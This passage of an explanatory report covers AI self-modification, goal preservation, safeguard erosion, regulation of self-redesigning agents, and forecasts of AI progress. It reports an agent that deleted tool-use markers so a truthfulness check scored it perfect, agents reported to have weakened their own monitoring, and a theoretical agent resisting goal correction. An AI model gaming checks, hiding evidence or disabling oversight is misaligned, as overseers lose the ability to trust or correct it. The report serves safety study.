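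HarnessX did complete this step by alternating between improving the harness and training the model on traces from successive harnesses. This added 4.7% to the gain from harness changes alone. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) names two other systems, Co-Harness and WHALE, that alternate in the same way.

### Costs and gains at each layer

The table compares the layers using the experiments described so far. The gains come from different tests and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the layers.

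| Layer | Cost of one trial | Speed of feedback | Undoing a change | Legibility | Demonstrated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | About $275 in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Minutes to hours | Restore the old files | High: text and code | 20.0% → 50.0% on SWE-bench, from a minimal harness |
| Training code | About 5 minutes on one GPU in autoresearch | Minutes for small models | Restore the code and retrain any model that used it | High, though the reason for a gain may be unclear | 11% less training time for a small model |
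| Network architecture | About 9 GPU-hours for 150 million weights | Hours for small models, weeks or more for large ones | Go back to a saved older model | Medium: readable formulas, but unclear effects on what the network learns | 0.4 to 1.9 points on three kinds of task, with 1.3 billion weights |
| Weights | Many scored attempts, plus the training | Depends on how quickly a grader can score attempts | Restore saved weights or remove the added ones | Low: a large set of numbers | 20 points over harness changes alone in SIA's legal task, scored on cases used for training |

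Harness trials can cost much less than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 on a harness for the model Kimi K3, which then solved 79 of 89 tasks, up from 69. An agent could test many harnesses for the price of one serious architecture experiment.

A change to a deeper layer can also undo work in the layers above it. Fan and Huang argue that a newly trained model may recover from errors differently or need different tools, so its predecessor's harness may no longer be the best one. Conversely, a model trained on traces from a single harness may come to rely too heavily on that harness's tools and stopping rules. A system that retrains its model would have to search for a harness again after each update, which adds work to every round.

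## Whether goals and safeguards survive self-modification

A system that can rewrite its tools, training code or weights may also change its goals or weaken the safeguards people gave it. This concern is older than language models. According to one influential argument, a capable system would protect its goals without being told to, which is reassuring if those goals are good but dangerous if they aren't.

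### Why a system would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A change to the system's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so the benefits of a faster algorithm and the harm from a mistake both persist. If an edit slightly alters the goal, the system will spend the rest of its existence pursuing the wrong thing, as judged by its present goal.

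*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. A random error or an arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning them. The agent now wants books to survive, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro expects such a system to study itself closely before it edits anything, and to write out its goal explicitly, because later versions will also make edits and could easily damage a goal buried in a complicated algorithm. The system would also resist people who tried to change its goal. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would oppose adding checkers to its goals because it would then play less chess.

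A system that normally protects its goals might still change them in some cases. It might delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and the system never expects to need it. It might also start to value retaliation, and let others know, to deter attacks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products.

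All of this assumes that the system has a definite goal. Omohundro argues that self-improvement would produce one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles without ever being better off. But such an agent has no single goal to help it decide which preference to drop. It has a reason to become more consistent, but the argument doesn't show what it would end up wanting.

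### Judging by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function that it will use from the next step on. It picks the action with the highest value

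Q = E[u + γV]

Here u is the utility of what happens next, V is the value of everything after that, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later outcomes count for less, and E is an average over possible futures. The agents differ in which utility function they use for u and in whether V reflects how the change will affect their later behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent program that earns rewards for winning at chess. It discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. It now has two options. Suppose ten games remain. If the program keeps its goal, it will win six of them. If it replaces the goal, it will no longer care which moves it makes and will win only one. Leaving out the discount γ, the three agents value the options as follows:

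| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will play as well as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its play will change | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent gets a perfect score forever and has no further reason to play chess. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no reason to adopt a new goal, but it may damage itself by accident because it values the options equally. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicts. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first choice is optimal, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in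 the situations that arise. It can still accept harmless changes, such as code that does the same thing faster.

This result requires the agent to know exactly what each modification will do, which is difficult, and the Löbian obstacle makes it even harder when the successor will act on its own proofs. The theorem also leaves open another kind of cheating, in which an agent that would never change its utility function could still tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins. Omohundro advises defining the goal by what should happen in the world rather than by a counter of wins. This advice is sensible for chess but much harder to follow for a goal such as useful research.

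Goal preservation also has a serious drawback. If the designers specified the utility function wrongly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will have a reason to switch off that learning. It may even stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Why language-model agents fit neither case

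An agent built from a language model has no identifiable utility function. Its weights, instructions and saved notes all shape its behaviour, and an agent that edits its harness can change the instructions and notes but not the weights.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, benchmark scores largely determine which edits the search builds on. The agent doesn't make that choice, and its present and future goals play no part in it. An edit that makes the agent less cautious can spread if it raises the score, even if the model would have advised against it when asked. These agents can't predict well how editing themselves will change their behavior, so the ignorant agent is the closest match of the three types, though it has a definite goal, which these agents may lack.

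A more capable model might consider the consequences of an edit and reject it if it conflicted with the model's aims. Omohundro's argument would then apply much better, as would the concern about models resisting correction. For present systems, it makes more sense to ask what the search rewards and which safeguards it does not measure.

### A perfect score from a missing marker

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to make an agent more truthful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given very long input, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. One log contains a report that six tests had passed, although none had run.

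The search ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on just three tasks from SWE-bench. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for not inventing any tool use and, if it had invented none, up to one more for using real tools in all its calls to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They report that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see these functions, though they give no figures.

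One version scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting a supposed tool result when no tool had run. These changes reduced the problem without gaming the score.

Another version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, the agent removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect invented results, and the model could go on producing them.

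The comments in the edited code describe the change as a switch to a "structured format", so it looks like routine tidying. It is unclear whether the model was trying to raise its score or just reorganising the log. Either way, the cheating version outscored the honest one, and a search that returned the top scorer would have returned it. Hiding the check did not prevent this because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced.

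### Losing safeguards without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when an agent does not change its checks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, even without an attacker. They tested changes to memory, workflow, tools and weights.

In the memory test, a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench tasks and condensed its experience into written strategies. In the workflow test, a search program called AFlow spent 20 iterations looking for a better sequence of model calls for programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B. Shao and colleagues then measured how often each system refused requests for harmful code:

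| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6% in the memory test and from 54.4% to 83.1% in the workflow test. The fixes were short instructions, such as to treat memories as references rather than rules. They helped, but neither system became as safe as it had been at the start.

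The model's weights didn't change in either test, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that a model's refusals will stay the same. The memory test only compared using strategies with using none, so part of the fall could come simply from filling the model's input with coding advice.

The workflow result is more instructive because the new workflow looks harmless. It asks the model for three solutions and selects one. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time and its three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals only 0.363³ ≈ 5% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Real attempts by the same model are not independent, so this is only a rough explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step tended to select more detailed answers. In one case, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated attack. The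 Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent has a similar step. Repeated attempts make a model more likely to succeed, including at tasks it should refuse.

An agent can also learn bad shortcuts from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the history. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a person who had been shot.

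Because the researchers wrote these histories, the test measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often such records arise. One did arise on its own in a separate simulation of 100 customer-service interactions. The agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the test at round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed. Each test used only ten questions, so the results are imprecise, but occasional checks could easily miss a failure this sudden.

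The results on tools are weaker evidence about self-modification itself. In 25 scenarios, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it where security mattered. For example, a tool that unpacks archives might later receive one designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The study didn't compare this with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so the result may mostly reflect insecure programming. Still, a mistake in a stored tool can affect many later tasks.

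Agents were even worse at checking other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools for an agent's harness. The best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples. An explicit instruction to assess safety raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

Training the weights reduced safety more slowly. Every model that trained on tasks it had generated became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. An agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites after learning from its own failures. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

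These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better. But with any model, if the evaluator rewards only performance, nothing in the search protects a safeguard that the evaluator doesn't measure.

### Drift from one round to the next

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to track this kind of change by having the small model Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times. Their "Goal Drift Index" combined changes in meaning, wording, format and statistical patterns, with most weight on meaning. The average index for each type of task was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44. The model broke none of the study's rules in coding and mathematics, but broke them 170 times in 63 tasks that tested truthfulness, including 91 times when it made something up.

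The study is only indirect evidence about self-modification, because the model revised its answers and not its own structure. The index also rises when an answer improves, and runs ended when they crossed the limit, which helped keep the averages low. Some of the reporting is unreliable, since the paper gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The contrast between types of task is still plausible, because a program can check whether code is valid much more easily than whether a claim is true.

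Any rule that compares each version only with its parent can miss a gradual loss of safeguards. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each accepted edit removes 2% of the remaining refusals. After 30 edits, it will refuse only 54% of harmful requests. On a test of 100 requests, a two-point drop could easily be due to chance, so every edit might pass. Comparing each new version with the original as well would reveal the decline long before the thirtieth edit.

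### Keeping safeguards outside the editable surface

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but could not yet explain it satisfactorily. Whatever the cause, a safeguard is more secure if the agent cannot change it.

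Designers usually keep the evaluator, the permissions and the logs where the agent can't edit them. An agent that could edit the evaluator could give itself a better score. If it could change its permissions, it could reach files or networks that its designers had closed off, and if it could edit the logs, it could remove the evidence of either. The Darwin Gödel Machine also runs its agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

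The missing markers show that these boundaries have to protect the evidence a test relies on as well as the test itself. In a safer version of the hallucination experiment, a separate program would run each tool and record each run. The agent would receive the result but could not change the record. The check would compare the model's claims with that record, so deleting markers from the agent's own log would not affect it.

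This would stop tampering, but it would not fix a poor measure. An agent might still earn the second point for each task by making a pointless tool call every time. The controller that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for a game of household chores also did not tamper with the evaluator, but it bypassed the small model it was supposed to help.

Omohundro doubts that barriers can hold a highly capable system, which would treat them as problems to solve. If it couldn't edit its own code, it might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old code and edit that instead. A harness around a model with fixed weights is already such a layer, although people put it there. Omohundro concludes that designers should accept self-improvement and focus on giving the system good goals. That may be right for systems far more capable than people, but for weaker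 ones a barrier still prevents accidental damage and makes deliberate interference easier to notice.

The main drawback of a fixed safeguard is that the system can't improve it. In the hallucination experiment, the honest version began with better logging, so locking the logging code would have blocked its first step along with the cheating. Keeping an outside record avoids this conflict, because the agent can then edit its own log freely. The evaluator has no such easy solution. If its tests contain a mistake, the search will keep exploiting it until a person notices. Once the agent passes every test, the scores can't guide further improvement, and someone has to write harder tests.

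General intelligence requires a wide range of abilities, and the wider the range, the more tests a self-redesigning system needs. If the evaluator is to stay outside the system's control, people have to write or approve those tests, so progress depends partly on how fast they can do it. Letting the system revise its own standards would remove this delay, but it would also remove the safeguard of an evaluator that the system can't control.

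A partial compromise is to have the evaluator measure safety too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-modification could improve an agent's safeguards or make it more transparent if the tests rewarded those qualities, and the version that scored 1.67 is a small example. Designers could also give Self-Harness a third set of tasks, made up of harmful requests, and reject any edit that makes the agent refuse them less often. This rule would have to allow for chance variation in the refusal rate, and an agent could still become worse in some way that the third set didn't cover.

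### Whether readable changes are safer

Self-modification is arguably safer in the harness than in the weights, because a harness edit is text or code. A person can read it, ask what it is for and restore the old version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which agent each version came from and what changed. This helps a reviewer find the exact edit that removed the markers, a change of a few dozen lines in one file. Nobody could find the cause of a model's lost caution by reading millions of altered weights. If some progress will come from self-modification anyway, it may be better for it to come from edits that people can inspect.

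The number of edits makes review harder, though perhaps less than one might expect, because a reviewer needs to read only the edits that led to the version people plan to use. At 20 minutes each, reading all the edits from a search of 150 iterations would take 50 hours, but the version with the perfect score had only two edits behind it. An agent that keeps editing itself during ordinary use is harder to review because it has no final version.

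Complexity is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues compare two attempts to give an agent more precise file editing. One added about 30 lines to the tool, and the other added about 160, including a rule that rejects any edit that leaves a file less than 30% similar to the original. A programmer can understand this rule quickly but will struggle to predict how often it will block a legitimate edit. After many rounds, such rules start to interact. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce internal logic that people can't interpret.

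Even simple edits can have effects that a reviewer can only discover by running the agent, because they depend on how the model responds. AFlow's workflow, which makes three attempts and chooses among them, would pass almost any code review, and so would most of the notes in an agent's memory. GPT-5.6 Luna's cuts to its message history were also easy to read, but they badly damaged its performance.

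Legibility is therefore most useful against tampering. A program could flag every edit that touches logging, permissions or network access and send it to a person, who would then have far fewer changes to read. Legibility is much less useful against losses like those in the memory and workflow tests, which came from combining an innocuous edit with an unchanged model and show up only in tests of behaviour.

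Undoing an edit also has limits. Restoring the old files removes a bad tool but does not recover the data it has leaked or the refunds it has paid. The agent's memory may contain lessons learned while the bad edit was in place, so developers would have to restore an earlier version of the memory too. If they have trained a new model on records from the faulty harness, the edit's effects may have passed into the model's weights, and they would have to restore an older model as well. The safety advantage of harness edits is greatest when people review them before the agent does real work, and it shrinks as the harness becomes a source of training data.

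## Assessing a system that keeps changing after it has been tested

A safety test measures one model in one harness. If the agent later builds itself a better harness, the test result describes a system that is no longer in use. People cause the same problem when they put a released model into a new harness, but an agent that edits itself can change without anyone deciding it should or even noticing.

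The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, partly addresses this problem. Under its safety chapter, companies with the most advanced models should consider "other software into which the model may be integrated" as far as they can reasonably foresee it, but a harness that the agent has yet to write is hard to foresee.

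### Crossing a danger threshold

Suppose a company tests whether an agent can find exploitable flaws in software, and requires extra safeguards if the agent scores 45% or more. After release, the agent's harness improves by as much as one of the harnesses that Seyoum and Mittur evolved for hardware debugging. They gave the model five attempts at each of 12 tasks:

| Measure | Original harness | Evolved harness |
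|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on the first attempt | 17% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 42% | 75% |
| Share of all attempts that were correct | 28% | 33% |

The agent was below the threshold on all three measures before the change, so the company would have released it without the extra safeguards. After the change, it is over the threshold on two of them.

The jump in the first row is probably mostly luck. At the 28% success rate across all attempts, we would expect about 3.4 successes in 12 first attempts, but there were two. At 33%, we would expect four, but there were six. The second row is more worrying. An attacker who can try five times and see which attempt worked needs only one success, so the agent has become much more dangerous when used by such an attacker, although its average success rate has hardly changed. An attacker who would be caught after one failure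 gains far less. A company therefore needs a measure that fits the threat before it can say whether a new harness matters.

Some of the gain came from finishing more attempts. Similarly, if a company runs its safety test in a harness that often crashes, an agent that fixes the crashes could cross the test's threshold without learning anything new.

### More ability or fewer safeguards

A harness edit can make an agent better at a harmful task, or it can remove something that stopped the agent from doing it. If an agent refuses 98% of harmful requests and succeeds at 30% of those it attempts, 0.6% of harmful requests lead to harm. An edit that raises the success rate to 45% increases that share to 0.9%. An edit that instead lowers the refusal rate to 80% increases the share to 6%, even though the agent is no more capable.

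Changes in ability and changes in safeguards need different tests. Testers should switch refusals off when measuring ability, since a refusal hides what the model can do, but they should test safeguards on the agent exactly as users will run it. The Code calls for companies to report both results, comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. But a single edit can affect both ability and safeguards, as with AFlow's three-attempt workflow.

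### What testers can do

The most direct approach is to test the model in the strongest harness available, but there may not be one that is strongest on every task. The evolved harness in the table failed all five attempts at a task that the original harness could solve. Testers could run several harnesses and count a task as solved if any of them solves it. This gives a more cautious estimate, but it multiplies the testing required and still leaves out harnesses that nobody has built yet.

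The Code requires a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that somebody later disables. It doesn't set the size of the margin, which is the difficult part. In the example, a margin of five points would cover the rise in correct attempts. To cover the rise in tasks solved at least once, the company would have to hold back any agent that scored above about 12%, including many harmless ones.

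Testers could instead measure how well the agent improves itself. They would give it a copy of its own harness, a budget and some practice tasks, then run the danger test on whatever it builds. This approach seems to fit the problem best, and benchmarks of harness-improving skill already exist. But the result depends on the budget, and an agent in daily use may have far more time and experience to learn from than the test allowed. A user could also have a stronger model edit the harness. A large improvement is therefore good reason for concern, but a small one is only mildly reassuring.

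Another approach is to retest after certain changes. The Code suggests triggers such as elapsed time, extra computation while the model runs, or new "affordances" (things the model's surroundings let it do). Small edits can add up without any one triggering a retest, so the company should compare each version with the last one it fully tested. False alarms are also likely. In another of Seyoum and Mittur's experiments, a new harness raised the average score on four tasks from 0.375 to 0.725, but on the full set of 12 it solved no more tasks than the old one.

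Limiting which parts of itself a system can edit reduces the number of changes that need testing. It also reduces performance somewhat, and it doesn't guarantee safety. Shao and colleagues found that even a change confined to an agent's memory can make the agent refuse far less often.

Finally, a company can keep a signed version history. For each version, a program outside the agent's control computes a digital fingerprint of the harness files, memory and model. It adds the previous version's fingerprint and signs the record with a key that the agent can't reach. If anyone later alters an old entry, the fingerprints will no longer match. The history shows which version was running when something went wrong, but not whether that version was safe. If the agent's memory changes after every task, every task produces a new version.

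These measures work better together. An agent could draft edits in a separate copy, and the company could test the accumulated edits once a month and allow only signed versions to run. At twenty edits a day, the company would then run one full assessment a month instead of about 600. But the agent couldn't use its improvements until the next release, which would remove much of the speed that makes self-modification attractive.

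### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices before anyone makes them. A device's maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. The plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

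The maker of a program that detects an irregular heartbeat might plan to retrain it each year on data from new hospitals. It would release the new version only if that version catches at least 92% of cases and does no worse than the old one for any age group. The regulator doesn't need to see the new weights in advance, because it has already approved the test they must pass.

A plan for a self-modifying agent could work in much the same way. It would list the files the agent may edit, the tests each release must pass and the conditions for restoring an older version. This would work much better for an agent with a narrow job, such as processing invoices, than for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list all of a general-purpose agent's uses or set a pass mark for each.

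Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them afterwards, with looser alarm settings for patients rated low-risk. The maker of the first program updates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the update slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the second program may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Agents that pass work to one another could have the same problem whenever one of them edits itself.

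### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

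According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that "continue to learn" after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

It is unclear whether an agent that rewrites its harness qualifies for this exception. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That could fit an agent that refines its notes. But the recital also gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, and an agent that replaces its own control loop has arguably made one. CERRE likewise lists new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes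 that can alter a system's risks.

The word "pre-determined" causes a deeper difficulty, because self-redesign is useful largely when it finds changes that nobody had thought of. A provider could specify in advance the limits on edits and how they will be tested, as in an FDA plan, but not the edits themselves. The Act doesn't specify whether that is enough. As of June 2026, the Commission had yet to publish its guidelines on substantial modification, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of early adopters complains that the definition is vague. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which gives them a reason to write as many possible changes into it as they can.

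It is also unclear who is responsible for a system that modifies itself. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, that company becomes its provider and takes on the legal duties, but the Act has no matching rule for self-modification. CERRE raises a related problem with general-purpose agents, which might start doing high-risk work, such as ranking job candidates, without anyone having deployed them for it.

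None of these high-risk rules applies yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement.
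- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The text doesn't specify who has to make the changes. An agent sold in 2027 could therefore lose its exemption by redesigning itself in 2028, possibly before its provider noticed the change.

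### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on, have applied since August 2025. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* summarises Commission guidance under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the test as whether the modification used a third of the computation used to train the original. Editing a harness involves no training, so it would never meet this test, however much it improved the agent.

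The Code of Practice comes closer to covering harness changes. A company that follows it must update its safety report if a model's capabilities or affordances change materially, such as through "access to additional tools", or if there is a change in how the model is built into larger systems. Each update includes a changelog, and for its most capable models a company normally sends a new report at least every six months.

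The timing requirement is weaker, though. If the update results from "a deliberate change to a model", the company has to finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. For other changes, it only has to update the report within a reasonable time after learning of them. An agent that writes itself a better tool on a customer's computer probably falls under the second rule, because the company did not make the change and the model's weights are the same. The company may never learn of the change unless it monitors how customers' agents develop.

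### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in force. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and doesn't mention harnesses, tools or instructions. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party. A customer's agent that rewrites its harness after release doesn't clearly trigger this requirement, because the model is unchanged and the developer has not deployed anything.

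The law lets companies set the threshold. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company could therefore count a major harness change as a substantial modification, but the law doesn't require it to.

Some company frameworks have included triggers of this kind. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. It used calendar time because the company had no good way to measure the improvement itself. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered significant changes in how an existing model was deployed, including major new features. Both triggers could apply to a better harness that the company built, but they weren't designed for one that an agent builds after release. A time limit would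 at least prompt a reassessment in that case.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports will reveal a dangerous change only after something has gone wrong. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company retests its agents often enough, but yearly audits are far too infrequent to replace those tests.

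SB 53 is more useful for agents that work inside AI companies, where self-modification may well advance fastest. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty doesn't depend on a new model or a release, so it can cover an agent that has changed only its harness. But an agent that accepts one edit a day would go through about 90 versions between quarterly summaries.

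## What self-redesign means for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and its growth is fairly easy to predict because companies have to order chips and build data centres well in advance. But an agent that rewrites its own harness can improve without any training, and a forecast based on compute alone would leave out that gain. The error would be much larger if each gain made the next one come sooner.

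### Converting a better harness into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed a common scale for the two kinds of progress. The "compute-equivalent gain" of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to raise performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompts, tools and harnesses, had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

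Suppose that, in a plain harness, models score 6 points higher on some benchmark for every tenfold increase in training compute. A new harness then raises one model's score from 40% to 49%. Its compute-equivalent gain is

10^(9/6) ≈ 32

If training compute grows fourfold each year, a forecast based on compute alone would have put a score of 49% another two and a half years away.

Whether tuning a model's harness helps more than switching to a larger model depends heavily on how the benchmark counts success. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on legal cases, tuning GPT-OSS-20B's harness improved results more than switching to the larger GPT-OSS-120B when the model had one attempt at each case, but less when it had 64.

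Forecasters also have to avoid counting gains twice. A trend line through past benchmark scores already includes years of harness improvements by people, so self-redesign changes the forecast only if it produces gains faster than people did. If the harness in the example helped later models equally, models would reach each score two and a half years earlier, but the rate of progress would stay the same. Loops that edit only the harness have levelled off in most experiments, so a one-off gain of this kind describes them fairly well. A loop that speeds up the development of new models would make the trend line steeper.

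### Software that improves software

A simple growth model describes this second kind of loop. S is the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. R is all the research done so far, and r measures how well research pays off:

S = Rʳ

Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easier ideas are gone, but research also goes twice as fast. Therefore

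time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

This is about 1.19 if r is 0.8, and about 0.89 if r is 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Fifth | 24 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth | 57 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| First ten together | 25 years | 10 years | 6 years |

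The strong version of premise 5 requires r above 1. With r at 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. No real technology could double infinitely many times, so r would have to fall, and the model can't predict when. The weak version can hold even with r at 0.8, since the software keeps improving, though more and more slowly.

If a loop edits only the harness, its software can't get better than the best possible harness for the model it uses. As the loop approaches this limit, r falls towards zero, so the loop doesn't fit any of these columns for long. The limit changes when a company trains a new model.

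Nobody knows r well enough to say which column applies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, which is wide enough to allow very different futures.

### Whether experiments hold AI research back

The growth model leaves out the computers researchers need to test ideas. If the stock of chips stays the same, doubling S might speed up research by a factor of only 2ᵃ, where a is less than 1. The ratio above becomes 2^(1/r − a). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so a is one half. Even with r at 1.2, each doubling would then take 26% longer than the last, and progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

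People who think compute will be a bottleneck expect *a* to be low, because a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The main reply is that better researchers learn more from each experiment. If improved software also brings better "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results, researchers can make more progress with the same chips.

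*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability on eight AI research tasks. A sample task, which was published but not used, is to choose the best training text for a small model from a large pool of web pages in nine languages. To keep programming skill from affecting the comparison, the model under test only describes experiments and draws conclusions. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip for at most 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. If that expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

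Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so the newest models reach a good result much sooner. But the quality of the final result, regardless of the chip time used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

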